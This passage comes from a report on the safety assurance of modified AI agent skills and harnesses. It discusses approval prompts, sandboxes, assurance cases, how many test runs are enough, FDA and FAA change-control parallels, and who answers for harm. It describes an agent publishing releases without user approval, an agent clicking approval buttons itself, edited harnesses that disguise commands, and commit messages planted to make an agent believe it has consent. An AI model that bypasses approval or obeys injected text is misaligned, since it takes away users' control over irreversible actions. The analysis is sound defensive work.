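A harness can enforce its limits reliably only if the harness itself is intact. Badhe and colleagues assume, among other things, that nobody has compromised the system prompts or sandbox enforcement. Gandhi and colleagues also assume an intact harness with its approval settings in effect. These assumptions are reasonable for studying a bad skill, but they don't hold for a fork of Codex whose owner has deleted the approval code. The owner may have meant no harm, since people also relax rules in forks because the rules slow them down.

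The table compares five limits when someone edits the skill and when someone edits the harness.

| Limit | After an edit to the skill | After an edit to the harness |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in SKILL.md | May disappear | May have a different effect |
| An approval prompt from the harness | Remains, unless the skill can approve its own tools | May disappear |
| A sandbox that the harness sets up | Remains | May disappear |
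| A separate account or container that the deployer sets up | Remains | Remains |
| Approval by a person on the publishing service | Remains | Remains |

The last two limits hold only if the deployer controls the container's settings and the agent can't approve its own release. A fork that supplies its own start-up script can loosen the container's settings. If the harness runs under the maintainer's login and can use the maintainer's open browser session, it might click the approval button itself. As with the Codex sandbox, the container doesn't restrict tools on outside servers.

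An edited harness can also undermine an approval prompt without deleting it. It might shorten the displayed command, so that the user approves something different from what runs. An approval page on the publishing service avoids this by showing the release the service has received.

A deployer can test the outer limits without involving a model. A small script, started from inside the harness, tries to read a decoy file, contact a forbidden address and publish an empty release. All three attempts should fail in both the original harness and the fork. A fork that passes this test can still be unsafe in other ways, because the agent can damage anything the container lets it change. But for `release-notes`, the most important property would no longer depend on step 3, the model or the harness.

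### What the limits cost

Strict rules about combinations would exclude many useful plugins. Under the policy of Wang and colleagues, 57% of the ClawHub skills would fail on their own, and refusing every flagged pair among the rest would mostly block harmless pairs. The researchers also propose a check at installation, taking less than a millisecond, that compares the abilities of the whole set before and after adding a skill. The check reports only new combinations, so it gives no more warnings once the set has every ability. If it counted the harness's own abilities, a typical coding agent would have every ability before its first skill was installed.

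Targeted repairs preserve more of what skills can do. After the repairs by Gandhi and colleagues, the affected skills could still do their documented jobs in 53 of 55 cases. The results for the other two are unknown because the sandbox blocked software downloads that the replacement skills needed. The researchers also warn that changing a setting to control one skill can affect other work. For example, if a user withdraws advance approval for shell commands, the harness may start requiring approval for commands unrelated to that skill.

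Separate sessions require a person to copy text between them, and requiring approval on the publishing service prevents unattended releases. A team that publishes many times a day may find either limit intolerable and remove it, as the developer did with step 3. Limits are more likely to last if they apply to the few actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing, sending and deleting, and leave the agent free to read the project and run its tests. For the maintainer of `release-notes`, that means one approval for each release.

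## What an assurance case must show after a change

A reviewed script, a clean scan and a working approval prompt each support part of the claim that `release-notes` won't publish without approval. An assurance case is a structured argument that links such a claim to its evidence and assumptions so that other people can check the reasoning. Engineers who work on safety-critical systems often call it a safety case. When someone changes the skill, the case helps them work out which evidence to collect again.

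### A small case for `release-notes`

The main claim should identify the system, the model version, the tools and the operating conditions, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends. Suppose the maintainer can do only a few hundred test runs and so weakens the original claim from one run in a thousand to one in a hundred. The new claim is that in ordinary use, with this model, this version of Claude Code in Manual mode and this commit of `release-notes`, the agent publishes without the user's approval in fewer than one run in a hundred.

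An unapproved release can happen in two ways. A script or the project's own automation might publish as a side effect, or the agent might run the publishing command too soon. The maintainer therefore needs to support four smaller claims:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The installed files are the tested ones | Matching hashes | The installer compares them |
| No script publishes anything | A person's reading of `run_tests.sh` | The project doesn't publish automatically when a file changes |
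| The agent waits for a yes before it tries to publish | 300 test runs with no early attempt | Real requests and projects resemble those in the tests |
| The harness asks before it runs the publishing command | A test in which the user declines and nothing runs | Nobody has approved the command in advance |

The maintainer can multiply the rates in the last two claims only if the failures they describe are independent. If the agent tries to publish early in 1% of runs, and users wrongly approve the harness's prompt 10% of the time, multiplying gives 0.1%, which would restore the original claim. But a user who has just read "all tests passed, publishing now" may be more likely than usual to click yes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering such dependence, so the maintainer should treat the harness's prompt as extra protection and leave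 the claim at 1%.

A case can become invalid even if nobody edits the skill. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) points out that changes to a system's operation or environment can also invalidate evidence, and that an assumption may hold in one setting but not in another. Agents make this harder to manage. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), assurance cases traditionally assume a fairly stable product and people who manage its changes, whereas an agent's prompts, tools and model may all change quickly. One precaution is to set an expiry date, as the worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) does by limiting its main claim to three months.

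### Which evidence a change affects

Change-impact analysis means finding out what a change might invalidate. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016) describes a maker of industrial control systems that does this before every change to its code. Its engineers fill in a form where they record, among other things, whether the problem is safety-critical, how the change affects the system's general functions, and which shared library items it affects.

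Software can help identify which parts of a safety case a change affects. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes a method that starts with a map from the parts of a system to the parts of its safety case. Given a list of changes, the method follows the dependencies and marks each part of the case for revision, rechecking or reuse. If a developer replaces `run_tests.sh`, the map would lead to the claim that no script publishes anything. It should also lead to the claim that the agent waits, because the script's output becomes part of the model's prompt.

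For `release-notes`, the analysis might give these results:

| Change | Evidence that still stands | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | Script review, test of the harness's prompt | The 300 runs |
| New script | Test of the harness's prompt | Script review, and the runs if the model sees different output |
| New permission | Script review | Test of the harness's prompt, the 300 runs, and a check of combinations with other skills |
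| Move to another harness | Script review, if the same programs are available | Test of the new harness's prompt and all 300 runs, since a harness can change a model's behavior |
| Change of model | Script review, and the prompt test if a person or a fixed rule decides | The 300 runs |

Any edit to the files also requires a new hash. The middle column applies only if the assumptions behind the old evidence are still true, so someone who moves the skill to a project that publishes automatically can't rely on the script review alone.

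Rewording one sentence can be reason enough to rerun all 300 tests. In ordinary software, a developer can often trace which tests use the changed code, but *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) notes that a change to an agent doesn't directly show which test questions it affects. For example, a new sentence about writing style could influence how the model reads step 3, and a map of the files wouldn't show that.

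Logs from before a change can sometimes reduce the testing needed after it. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied stricter approval rules that refuse a risky command and let the agent try something else. They restored saved copies of the sandbox and reran only the parts of the logged runs that the new rules would have changed. This led to the same decisions as live tests and took half as many model calls as the smallest live test that could settle the decision, not counting the calls used to produce the original log. When they changed the model instead, the new model reproduced none of 99 logged runs, so the old log couldn't replace any new testing.

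### Comparing the versions before and after

Regression testing repeats earlier tests after a change to check whether anything has got worse. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of important cases and past failures, which a team reruns whenever the model, the prompt templates or the main documents change. The team looks for broken rules and ignores harmless differences in wording. The set for `release-notes` could include a user in a hurry and a project history that contains the words "approved for release", as well as the declined release and failing tests suggested earlier.

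*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that a single failure is hard to interpret because an agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time with no change to the system. *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore defines a regression as a statistically significant decline. *CASPER* (2026) recommends comparing groups of related cases, because one case provides too little evidence and an average over all cases can hide a problem that affects only some of them.

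Running both versions in the same situations makes the comparison more sensitive. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing agents that manage computer networks, uses McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs with different outcomes. Suppose the maintainer runs the old and new skill in 40 situations. Both versions behave the same way in 32 of them, and only the new version publishes early in the other eight. If the edit had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to go either way, so the chance of all eight going against the new version would be (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%.

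Small increases in the rate of a rare failure are much harder to detect. The maintainer would need about 23,500 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% at the usual 5% significance level. A short regression test can expose a deleted question, but passing it doesn't show that an edit is harmless.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a way to turn an old incident into a regression test by recording an agent's run and replaying it with chosen parts of the code replaced. A full replay needs no model calls, so it costs almost nothing. In six recorded failures with simulated model responses, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. A volunteer could use this method to check a new `run_tests.sh`, but recorded answers can't show how the model would respond to a reworded step 3.

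### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* in each run, independently of the others. It then completes *n* runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. *Physical AI* (2026) gives bounds of 13.9% after 20 runs without a failure and 5.8% after 50. After 300, the bound is about 1%, which is just enough to support the maintainer's weakened claim. One failure in those 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and the maintainer would then need about 475 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring it back below 1%.

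A tester who keeps adding runs until the result looks good can't use this formula, because it assumes that the number of runs was fixed in advance. Sequential tests allow early stopping without this problem. *Physical AI* cites a sequential test that reduced the number of trials for comparing robot policies by up to 32%.

The number of runs needed grows quickly when there are many versions. If people have made 50 variants of `release-notes` and each needs its own 300 runs, testing them all takes 15,000 runs. Supporting the original claim of one in a thousand for all 50 would take about 150,000.

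Spreading 300 clean runs evenly across the 50 variants would support a claim about the average failure rate, but it wouldn't be enough to assure each variant. With only six runs each, the upper bound on any single variant's failure rate would be 39%. One variant could fail that often while the other 49 never failed, and the average would still be only 0.8%.

The runs must also resemble real use. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cautions that statistical guarantees for agents hold only under assumptions that audits do not test.

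### Why clean runs don't cover an attacker

An attacker can deliberately choose inputs that make the agent fail. Suppose a particular commit message would make the agent act as if the user had already agreed to publish. If ordinary projects never contain this message, the agent may pass all 300 tests, and the 1% bound may be correct for ordinary use. But an attacker who discovers the message can make sure the agent reads it on every run, and the failure rate for that project could approach 100%.

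Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured failure rate depends on the test procedure and the assumed threat as well as on the model. In the chemistry experiments, for example, some agents that did well on direct requests did much worse under an adaptive attack.

Attack tests can still provide evidence if they distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones. Kaur gives the example of an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is safe rise by a factor of nine (0.9 ÷ 0.1). An attack that works equally well on both kinds of system provides no evidence. The maintainer could first try an attack on a deliberately weakened copy of the skill. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the real skill is little evidence of safety.

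Even a good set of test attacks covers only the methods the testers thought of, so requiring approval on the publishing service supports a claim about attackers better than such tests do.

### Planned changes to medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new application when a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for particular changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance for AI-enabled devices that FDA reissued in August 2025, divides a plan into three parts:

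- a description of each planned change
- a protocol with the tests and the results that the changed device must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

If a change to a medical device follows the predetermined change control plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. A significant change outside the plan will probably need one. In a 2024 draft for devices in general, FDA asks for "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated", as quoted in King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*. An earlier draft for AI devices also asked how the changes would affect one another and what their combined effect would be, according to Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2023).

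Insulin-dosing software is a close parallel to community-modified skills. Loop is an open-source app that people with type 1 diabetes build for themselves, and it uses glucose readings to adjust an insulin pump. The nonprofit Tidepool developed a version called Tidepool Loop and describes it as the first community-led diabetes innovation that FDA has cleared. FDA cleared it in January 2023, 767 days after receiving the application, according to 510k Database's *K203689 Tidepool Loop*.

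Tidepool supported its application with a study of people who already used the community version or had just started. The study followed 1,250 participants over 15 months, according to documents that FDA (2025) released with its clearance of DBLG2, a later insulin-dosing app. Only 175 of them belonged to the population for which Tidepool sought clearance, according to Innolitics' *Software as a Medical Device, Therapeutic, Real-World Evidence, Pediatric*. FDA found that the study group was not fully representative and required another study after the product went on sale.

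Tidepool Loop had no formal change control plan, but Tidepool applied the same idea by setting the tests for new pumps in advance. It could not distribute the app for use with a pump that hadn't passed them. DiMe's *Tidepool's Regulatory Journey* reports that these reviewed procedures let Tidepool add pumps and sensors without a new application. FDA did authorise a formal plan for DBLG2.

A maintainer could publish a similar plan for `release-notes`. It might let anyone replace the test script, as long as the new one reports a failure both when a test fails and when it finds no tests. A change to step 3 would fall outside the plan and require all 300 runs. But unlike a medical manufacturer, the maintainer doesn't control the people who make the changes, so each of them would have to run the tests and publish the results.

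### Reusing evidence after a rewrite

The company DEKA later rewrote Tidepool Loop in another programming language so that it could run inside DEKA's own insulin pump. DEKA tested whether the two programs behaved the same way, rather than repeating the clinical study. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes tests with 25 fixed sets of inputs, 15 realistic scenarios and about a million randomly generated days. The programs gave equivalent results on 99.76% of the random days. The other results, roughly 2,400, were analyzed individually, and the differences were traced to how the two devices round numbers.

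FDA accepted the original clinical evidence for the rewritten program and cleared the program in 82 days, according to the 510k Database. Shared evidence can't explain the whole difference from Tidepool's 767 days, since FDA had already examined the original design. But DEKA avoided repeating the most expensive part of the work by checking the assumption the old evidence depended on.

That evidence left uncertainty about the wider population. FDA concluded that the same uncertainty applied to DEKA's rewritten program, and said it would order a study of that program too. Tidepool's own follow-up study hadn't begun because Tidepool Loop was not yet on sale.

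Equivalence is harder to show for two versions of an agent than for two versions of Loop. Loop's calculations should give the same answer for the same inputs, apart from rounding. An agent may respond differently to the same request, so a tester has to compare failure rates, which takes many runs when failures are rare.

Approval can also leave users with older software. Loop and Learn (2025), a community group, notes that twiist, the commercial system that grew out of this work, uses an earlier version of the Loop algorithm. A maintainer who approves only fully tested versions of a skill may cause a similar delay, and some users will copy the newer, untested version instead.

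### Approved modifications to aircraft

Aviation regulators have long approved modifications designed by someone other than the aircraft's manufacturer. In the United States, the designer of a modification can get a supplemental type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA leaflet *How Do I Determine Supplemental Type Certificate (STC) Compatibility* explains that the agency evaluates only the modification named on the certificate. The installer must decide whether it is compatible with all the other modifications on that aircraft.

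Two approved aircraft modifications can be dangerous together. Skis may leave too little clearance for a larger propeller, and a satellite communications system may interfere with satellite navigation. These cases resemble the leak through `support-digest` and `site-news`.

The FAA leaflet gives installers a short list of questions, including whether the modification changes the aircraft's limits, such as its permitted weight, and whether it affects an area that someone has already modified. If the answer to any of them is yes, the installer has to investigate further. Someone installing a plugin could similarly ask whether it changes the agent's permissions, adds a way to send data out, or affects a file or command that another plugin uses.

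Some certificates cover a tested combination of modifications, so the installer has less to check. One certificate for the DHC-2, a small aircraft, allows a higher weight with a particular model of floats and includes window strengthening for aircraft with enlarged rear windows. The installer knows that these modifications work together, but must still check that a larger baggage area is compatible with them before adding one. Plugin authors could likewise publish the exact combinations of plugins and settings they have tested.

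Aviation rules also create a record of who uses a modification. *Responsibility of supplemental type certificate holders* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2006) requires the holder of a certificate to give written permission to anyone who uses it to alter an aircraft. The maintainer of `release-notes` has no record of who uses the skill.

### Whether volunteers can afford this

A volunteer who shares a free skill can't do the safety work that an aircraft or medical company does. Tidepool describes hundreds of code reviews and thousands of tests before clearance. If every skill required comparable work, many maintainers would probably stop sharing or ignore the rules.

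Test runs are the more affordable part. If a run costs 20 cents, 300 runs cost $60, and a dummy publishing service can count the unapproved releases automatically. Testing 50 variants separately would cost $3,000. Repeating the 300 runs after each of the 12 Codex security fixes mentioned earlier would cost $720, plus the time needed to set up the tests and investigate failures.

Sharing evidence between variants can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose 35 of the 50 variants have identical files, models, harnesses and permissions and differ only in the projects that use them. Another ten have new test scripts, and the last five have reworded instructions. One set of 300 runs could cover the first 35, and the other 15 would each need their own set, for a total of 4,800 runs instead of 15,000.

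If every test script may send the model only "pass" or "fail", the shared runs can also cover the ten new scripts, which would reduce the total to 1,800 runs. Each new script's author would still have to show that the script gives the right answer and publishes nothing.

These savings depend on checking the shared assumptions. Each user would need to compare hashes and settings, confirm that the project doesn't publish automatically, and try a few difficult requests in the project. Twenty clean runs would rule out only failure rates above about 14%, so the stronger claim would still rest on the argument that this project resembles the tested ones. A mistake in the shared evidence can also spread. If the original tests never included a user in a hurry, all 45 variants that rely on them have the same gap.

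People's time is the scarcest resource, and some claims need less of it than others. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes estimating the effort needed to renew each piece of evidence, automating the work for low-stakes claims and keeping manual review for the most serious ones. A program can compare hashes after every update, while a person reads any change to step 3.

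Making the publishing service require approval can reduce testing even further, because none of the 50 variants would then need 300 runs to show that it won't publish by itself. Each deployer would only have to confirm that the approval requirement works.

No fixed rule can ensure other claims, such as that release notes never reveal a security flaw too early. For these, a volunteer can make a narrower claim that gives the tested versions, the date and the number of runs, and include the tests in the skill's folder so that anyone who adapts the skill can rerun them.

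## Who should answer for a modified agent

A maintainer can put tests in a skill's folder but can't make anyone run them. Suppose a company copies the developer's version of `release-notes`, which no longer has the question in step 3. The company's agent then publishes a faulty release, and customers who install it lose data. Everyone who wrote, edited, listed, supplied or ran a part of the agent can blame someone else.

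### What "responsible" can mean

People who argue about such a case may mean different things by "responsible":

- Causing the harm means doing something without which it wouldn't have happened.
- Being responsible for preventing it means having a duty, beforehand, to take some precaution.
- Being accountable means owing the people harmed an explanation and a remedy, such as withdrawing the release and helping to restore the data.
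- Being legally liable means that a court can order the person to pay or to act.

The maintainer helped cause the bad release by publishing the skill, but had no duty to stop strangers from deleting a line. The company's release manager may have had a duty to check what the agent could publish, despite never having worked on the skill. The company owes its customers an explanation even if it took every sensible precaution, because they trusted its release.

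Responsibility for harm caused by a modified agent is better judged by who could have known about the danger and who could have done something about it than by who helped cause the harm. Almost everyone involved will have helped cause it in some way.

| Party | What it can know | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Original author | The intended use and the tests they ran | The first version and its documentation |
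| Maintainer | Contributions and flaws that people report upstream | What goes into new upstream releases |
| Fork owner | Their own edits, and which upstream changes the fork lacks | The fork's contents |
| Registry | Scan results and complaints about many skills | Listings, publishers' accounts and any files it hosts |
| Harness vendor | How the harness handles permissions and pins | Default settings, warnings and enforced limits |
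| Model developer | How the model behaves in tests | Training, and the rules for using the model |
| Deployer | Which parts run together, on what data | Whether the agent runs, and what it can reach |
| User | The request, and what the harness displays | Instructions and approvals |

One person may have several of these roles. Someone who runs Claude Code at home is both deployer and user, and if the agent rewrites one of its own skills, that person may never have read the modified version.

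### Making the last modifier answer

One proposal is that whoever changed the agent last should answer for it. The argument has three premises:

1. Safety evidence covers the version that people tested, so an edit leaves the new version without evidence.
2. The person who makes an edit knows what has changed.
3. Anyone who knowingly leaves a version without evidence should either supply new evidence or answer for the result.

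Each premise is partly true. Some evidence still holds after an edit. For example, a review of `run_tests.sh` remains valid when someone rewords step 3. People who edit a skill know which words they changed, but they may not know how a model will respond to the new ones. The harm may also have nothing to do with the edit. If someone corrects a spelling mistake in a copy that still has the faulty test script, this rule makes them answer for the script. That would give people a reason to avoid editing copies, even those that need repair.

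OpenAI's *Service terms* contain a similar rule. OpenAI promises to protect its API customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, but the promise lapses if the customer modified the output, combined it with other companies' products or disabled relevant safety features. As worded, it appears to lapse even if the modification was unrelated to the claim.

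A fairer rule would hold modifiers responsible only for the risk their edits add. It would cover the developer who deleted the question, but it would not settle who is responsible for flaws that existed before the edits.

### Making distributors answer

A registry can spread one person's mistake to thousands of computers. It can also examine a skill once for everyone who downloads it, and stop offering the skill if something is wrong. People may assume that somebody has checked a listed skill. On one view, a registry that benefits from this trust should answer for what it lists.

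Central checks work best for known malware. A registry's operators can't know that a particular user's project publishes automatically when its main branch changes, so they can't judge whether `release-notes` is safe there. Removing a listing also has little effect on skills that people copy from folder to folder. skills.sh's *Terms of use* tell people to review a skill and its source before installing it on any system that matters, which weakens the claim that they may rely on the listing.

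"Distributor" is also a very broad category. It includes a volunteer who puts a folder on GitHub, and skills.sh may list that folder without the volunteer having submitted it. A rule for all distributors would therefore fall on the people least able to bear it. A narrower rule for registries that host or recommend files is easier to defend. They should answer for checks they said they had done, and for leaving a harmful skill available after a credible report.

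### Making those who profit, or can prevent the harm, answer

Two separate principles often appear together here. The first is that whoever earns money from an activity should bear its costs. The second is that whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply should bear the costs, because that party will then have a reason to prevent it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the second principle in his 1970 theory of accident law.

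The two principles can make different people responsible. A harness vendor earns money from subscriptions but can't see how each customer's project publishes its releases. A volunteer might fix `run_tests.sh` in an hour and earn nothing from it.

The cheapest way to prevent harm may not prevent much of it. Suppose the faulty script gives each of 1,000 copies a 0.5% chance per year of causing a $10,000 loss. The expected annual loss is $50 per copy, or $50,000 in total.

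- Retesting a copy with 300 runs costs $60, so it costs a deployer more than it could save in a year.
- Writing a fix costs the maintainer $100 of their time. If a fifth of the copies adopt it, it saves $10,000 a year.
- A warning shown by the harness costs the vendor $5,000. If it raises the share of copies with the fix to half, it saves another $15,000.

The maintainer prevents the most harm per dollar, and the vendor prevents the most harm overall, but the vendor's warning prevents none until the maintainer has written the fix. A rule that picks a single best preventer would leave out one of them. Such a rule also makes it easy to judge in hindsight, since a precaution often looks cheap and obvious only after an accident.

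### Making the deployer answer

The deployer chooses to run the agent, decides what it can access and can switch it off. Only the deployer can see all the parts together. People harmed by the agent can also usually identify the deployer, but a customer who loses data has no practical way to find out who deleted a sentence from a skill that has since been copied three times.

These are strong reasons to make the deployer accountable to outsiders, but they don't show that the deployer could have prevented every harm. When four harnesses failed to check the commits they installed, a deployer who had pinned every plugin correctly could still have run the wrong code. A deployer may also be one person with a laptop. And if vendors and registries can rely on the deployer to pay, they have less reason to fix faults that only they can fix.

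The best answer to these objections is for the deployer to explain the failure and put things right for the people harmed. It can then make a claim against any party that failed at something that party controlled, such as a vendor whose harness ignored a pin. Such a claim depends on the deployer having records of what it ran, and on the other party not having excluded such claims in its terms.

### Four cases

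| Case | Last modifier | Distributor | Best preventer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with a known flaw | Perhaps the original author, if nobody edited the copy | Whoever offered the old version | The maintainer, then the copy's owner | The team running it |
| Edit that drops a confirmation step | The editor | Anyone who passed on the edited version | The editor, or the publishing service | The team running it |
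| Two plugins that cause harm together | Whoever installed the second plugin | Two registries that each saw one plugin | The deployer or the harness vendor | The deployer |
| New maintainer who publishes something harmful | The new maintainer | The registry that kept the listing | The old maintainer, before leaving | The team that installed the update |

Who should answer for the copy with a known flaw depends largely on who could have learned about the fix. According to Anthropic, Claude Code leaves automatic updates off by default for plugins from third-party marketplaces. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* also explains that if a plugin has a version number, users get an update only when its author changes that number. If a maintainer repairs the script but forgets to raise the number, existing users won't receive the fix.

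A registry can also delay a fix. According to Anthropic, its directory normally keeps serving the last published version of a listing while a new one waits for review or if the new one fails a check. New users can therefore still install the flawed version after a careful maintainer has prepared a fix. Maintainers should be responsible for publishing the fix and describing the danger clearly. They can't track down every copy, and the team running an old copy remains accountable for it.

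Responsibility is easiest to assign when an editor removes a confirmation step, because the editor made the dangerous change and could have known it was dangerous. Good intentions may reduce the blame but don't remove the duty to tell others. The Apache License, a common open-source licence, requires people who pass on modified files to state prominently that they changed them, but the equally common MIT License doesn't. Even under the Apache License, the notice doesn't have to mention that the edit removed a safeguard, so an editor who shares the modified skill should disclose the removal in its description.

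Plugin authors can't pass this duty to the harness by labelling an action as dangerous. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require authors to label tools that can take irreversible actions, and say these labels don't replace human confirmation. If the harness asked for confirmation and the user clicked yes without reading the request, the user shares responsibility for the release.

Neither plugin author did anything wrong in the case of `support-digest` and `site-news`. OpenAI's guidelines require each tool to work independently and forbid authors from telling the model to use another plugin. Two plugins can follow both rules and still leak a customer's email. The deployer should be accountable because it chose the pair and the data. How much it is to blame depends on whether the harness gave it any practical way to see or block the flow of private text.

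A handover creates a different problem, because users may have trusted the previous maintainer and now depend on someone else. Before listing a plugin in its directory, Anthropic checks that the submitter's GitHub account can push changes to the repository. A new maintainer with that access passes the check, whatever their intentions. Under some settings, later versions that pass automated checks are published automatically, so users might receive the new maintainer's work before learning that the maintainer has changed.

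The new maintainer should answer for what they publish. The previous maintainer should announce the handover and take some care in choosing a successor, but a permanent duty would mean volunteers could never leave. Even a careful choice can be wrong, as in the xz case. When control changes, registries could help by reviewing the next version by hand and asking existing users before updating.

### What registries and vendors accept in their terms

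The companies that run harnesses and registries mostly place responsibility on other people. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms*, which cover apps and connectors that link ChatGPT to outside services, make developers "solely responsible" for their apps. Developers must also cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims about those apps. OpenAI limits its total liability under the terms to $100.

OpenAI's user terms make users "solely responsible" for actions they take using apps. Users of OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, are responsible for what the agents do on their behalf and for supervising them appropriately. OpenAI also holds business customers responsible for all activity under their accounts.

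The developer and the user can each be solely responsible under their own contracts because each contract mainly settles what one of them can claim from OpenAI. Neither settles what the two owe each other, or what either owes a customer who never agreed to these terms and whose private email appeared on a website.

Anthropic has similar terms for its skill and plugin directories, which require publishers to cover claims arising from their software or from users' interactions with it. Anthropic may test a submission or remove it at any time, but accepts no duty to monitor it. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub doesn't maintain or patch other people's skills. Skills.sh offers its site and tools "as is", without warranty.

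Most open-source licences contain a similar "as is" clause, which protects people who share their work for free. The clause has a different effect when it protects a company that profits from a registry and knows far more about the skills in it than any single user does. Terms like these are good evidence of what the companies have agreed to do, but they are weak evidence of who should answer for a modified agent.

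### What a verification badge covers

Anthropic puts one of three labels on connectors, which link Claude to outside services. A Custom connector is one the user added and Anthropic hasn't reviewed. Anthropic has screened Community connectors without reviewing them in depth, and has run a functional test of each tool in Verified connectors. It warns that even the Verified label "isn't a security audit", and that developers can change their tools after the review. A Community connector can do as much as any other once a user grants it access.

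Updates also make badges less reliable in other directories. OpenAI lets eligible changes to a plugin's tool server go live after automated checks, though a changed skill needs a new upload. A badge would be more useful if it listed the version reviewed, the review date and the tests used, and if it disappeared when the tools changed.

Auditors can also disagree about an unchanged skill. One *Security Audit* (2026) on skills.sh reports that Snyk rated a skill that works with the hosting service Vercel as medium risk, because the agent reads pages and discussions that strangers may have written. Another *Security Audit* (2026) on skills.sh, dated the same minute, reports that Gen Agent Trust Hub rated the skill safe, while noting that malicious content might trigger its more sensitive actions. The auditors seem to have noticed much the same weakness and weighed it differently, so a user who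 sees only the word "safe" doesn't learn about the weakness.

### Reports, takedowns and notice

A person who finds a dangerous skill has to work out where to report it. On ClawHub, users report malicious or misleading listings to the registry, but report flaws in a skill's own code to the skill's publisher. OpenClaw's *Security* page limits ClawHub's security advisories to faults in the registry itself. Vercel accepts reports about malicious skills on skills.sh through its general security process, according to skills.sh's *Contact* page.

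Reporting code flaws to the publisher makes sense as long as the publisher responds. Anthropic requires publishers in its directories to have a way to receive such reports and to investigate them with reasonable care. If the author of an ordinary skill no longer maintains it, a report may reach nobody, and the registry may have no malicious behavior to act against. A registry could display a warning once a serious report has gone unanswered for, say, 30 days.

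The ClawHub registry can hide a listing while staff investigate, remove it, or ban the publisher's account. It lifts holds when an alarm proves false, and banned publishers can appeal. Anthropic allows one appeal against each decision. These safeguards matter because malicious skills are rare, so most scanner alarms about them are false, and a mistaken takedown can cut users off from a useful skill or its next fix.

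Taking down a skill protects people who haven't installed it yet, but may do little for those who have. Unit 42 describes early malicious skills on ClawHub that set up a scheduled job on the user's computer, so the attacker kept access even after the user removed the skill. These users need to know what to look for and which passwords to change.

ClawHub's moderation page describes emails to publishers when a scanner blocks their work, but no message to people who already have the skill. When a developer withdraws a plugin from Anthropic's directory, existing users stop receiving updates and may lose their copy. The owner of a Claude Code marketplace can mark a plugin as removed, and recent versions of the harness then apply the change for existing users. Both methods can stop a plugin from running, but neither includes an explanation of what the plugin may have done.

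People who copied a skill's folder are harder to warn, because no registry records who has a copy. GitHub can alert projects that declare a dependency on a vulnerable package, but copying a folder doesn't declare one. A harness could download a public list of hashes of withdrawn skills and check the files it loads against it on the user's computer, so nobody would need to record who installed what. This would miss edited copies, but the harness could warn people with identical ones the next time the agent started.

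### What governments advise

Official guidance assigns most of the work to organisations that build and run agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint advice from six agencies in five countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The advice gives an example in which several agents together approve a payment by mistake. Each makes part of the decision and the logs are scattered, so nobody can tell which component or design choice was at fault.

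The agencies advise organisations to decide in advance who owns the risk and who answers for errors. They recommend a list of approved tools and versions, regular checks that these are still secure, and logs of which tools the agent used. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and the agent should not be able to alter the logs. For `release-notes`, a named person could approve the skill's commit, and a log could record every publishing command and who agreed to it.

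The agencies also advise using only components that the system's owner fully understands. Few organisations could fully understand a skill with hundreds of indirect dependencies, so it is more realistic for them to refuse it or run it where it can do little damage. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk tasks. Mistakes about who answers for an agent would then do less harm, but many companies already use agents for riskier tasks.

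The Digital Transformation Agency, which advises Australian government bodies, similarly asks them to assign a person to answer for an agent's results and to agree with outside suppliers on who is accountable for what. A government body can make such an agreement with a company under contract, but a volunteer on GitHub has signed nothing, so the body would have to accept the whole risk, do the checking itself or pay someone to do it.

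Individuals have no risk owner or security team. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised them to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and to review what the agents do. The advice is sensible, but approval fatigue limits its effect. Harness vendors can do the most to help these users, by choosing safe defaults.

### What to ask of unpaid maintainers

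The maintainer of `release-notes` earns nothing from the copies and can't control what people do with them. If maintainers had to answer for every copy, their obligation would have no limit. Some would stop sharing, and others might share anonymously, which would make flaws harder to report.

Anthropic already requires developers in its directory to provide verified contact details, a support channel, documentation and at least three working examples. They must also maintain the software and deal with problems in reasonable time. Together with the promise to cover Anthropic's losses, these duties might suit a company that uses a plugin to attract customers, but they are a lot to accept for a free skill. Authors can avoid them by leaving a skill out of the directory, and people can still copy its folder from GitHub.

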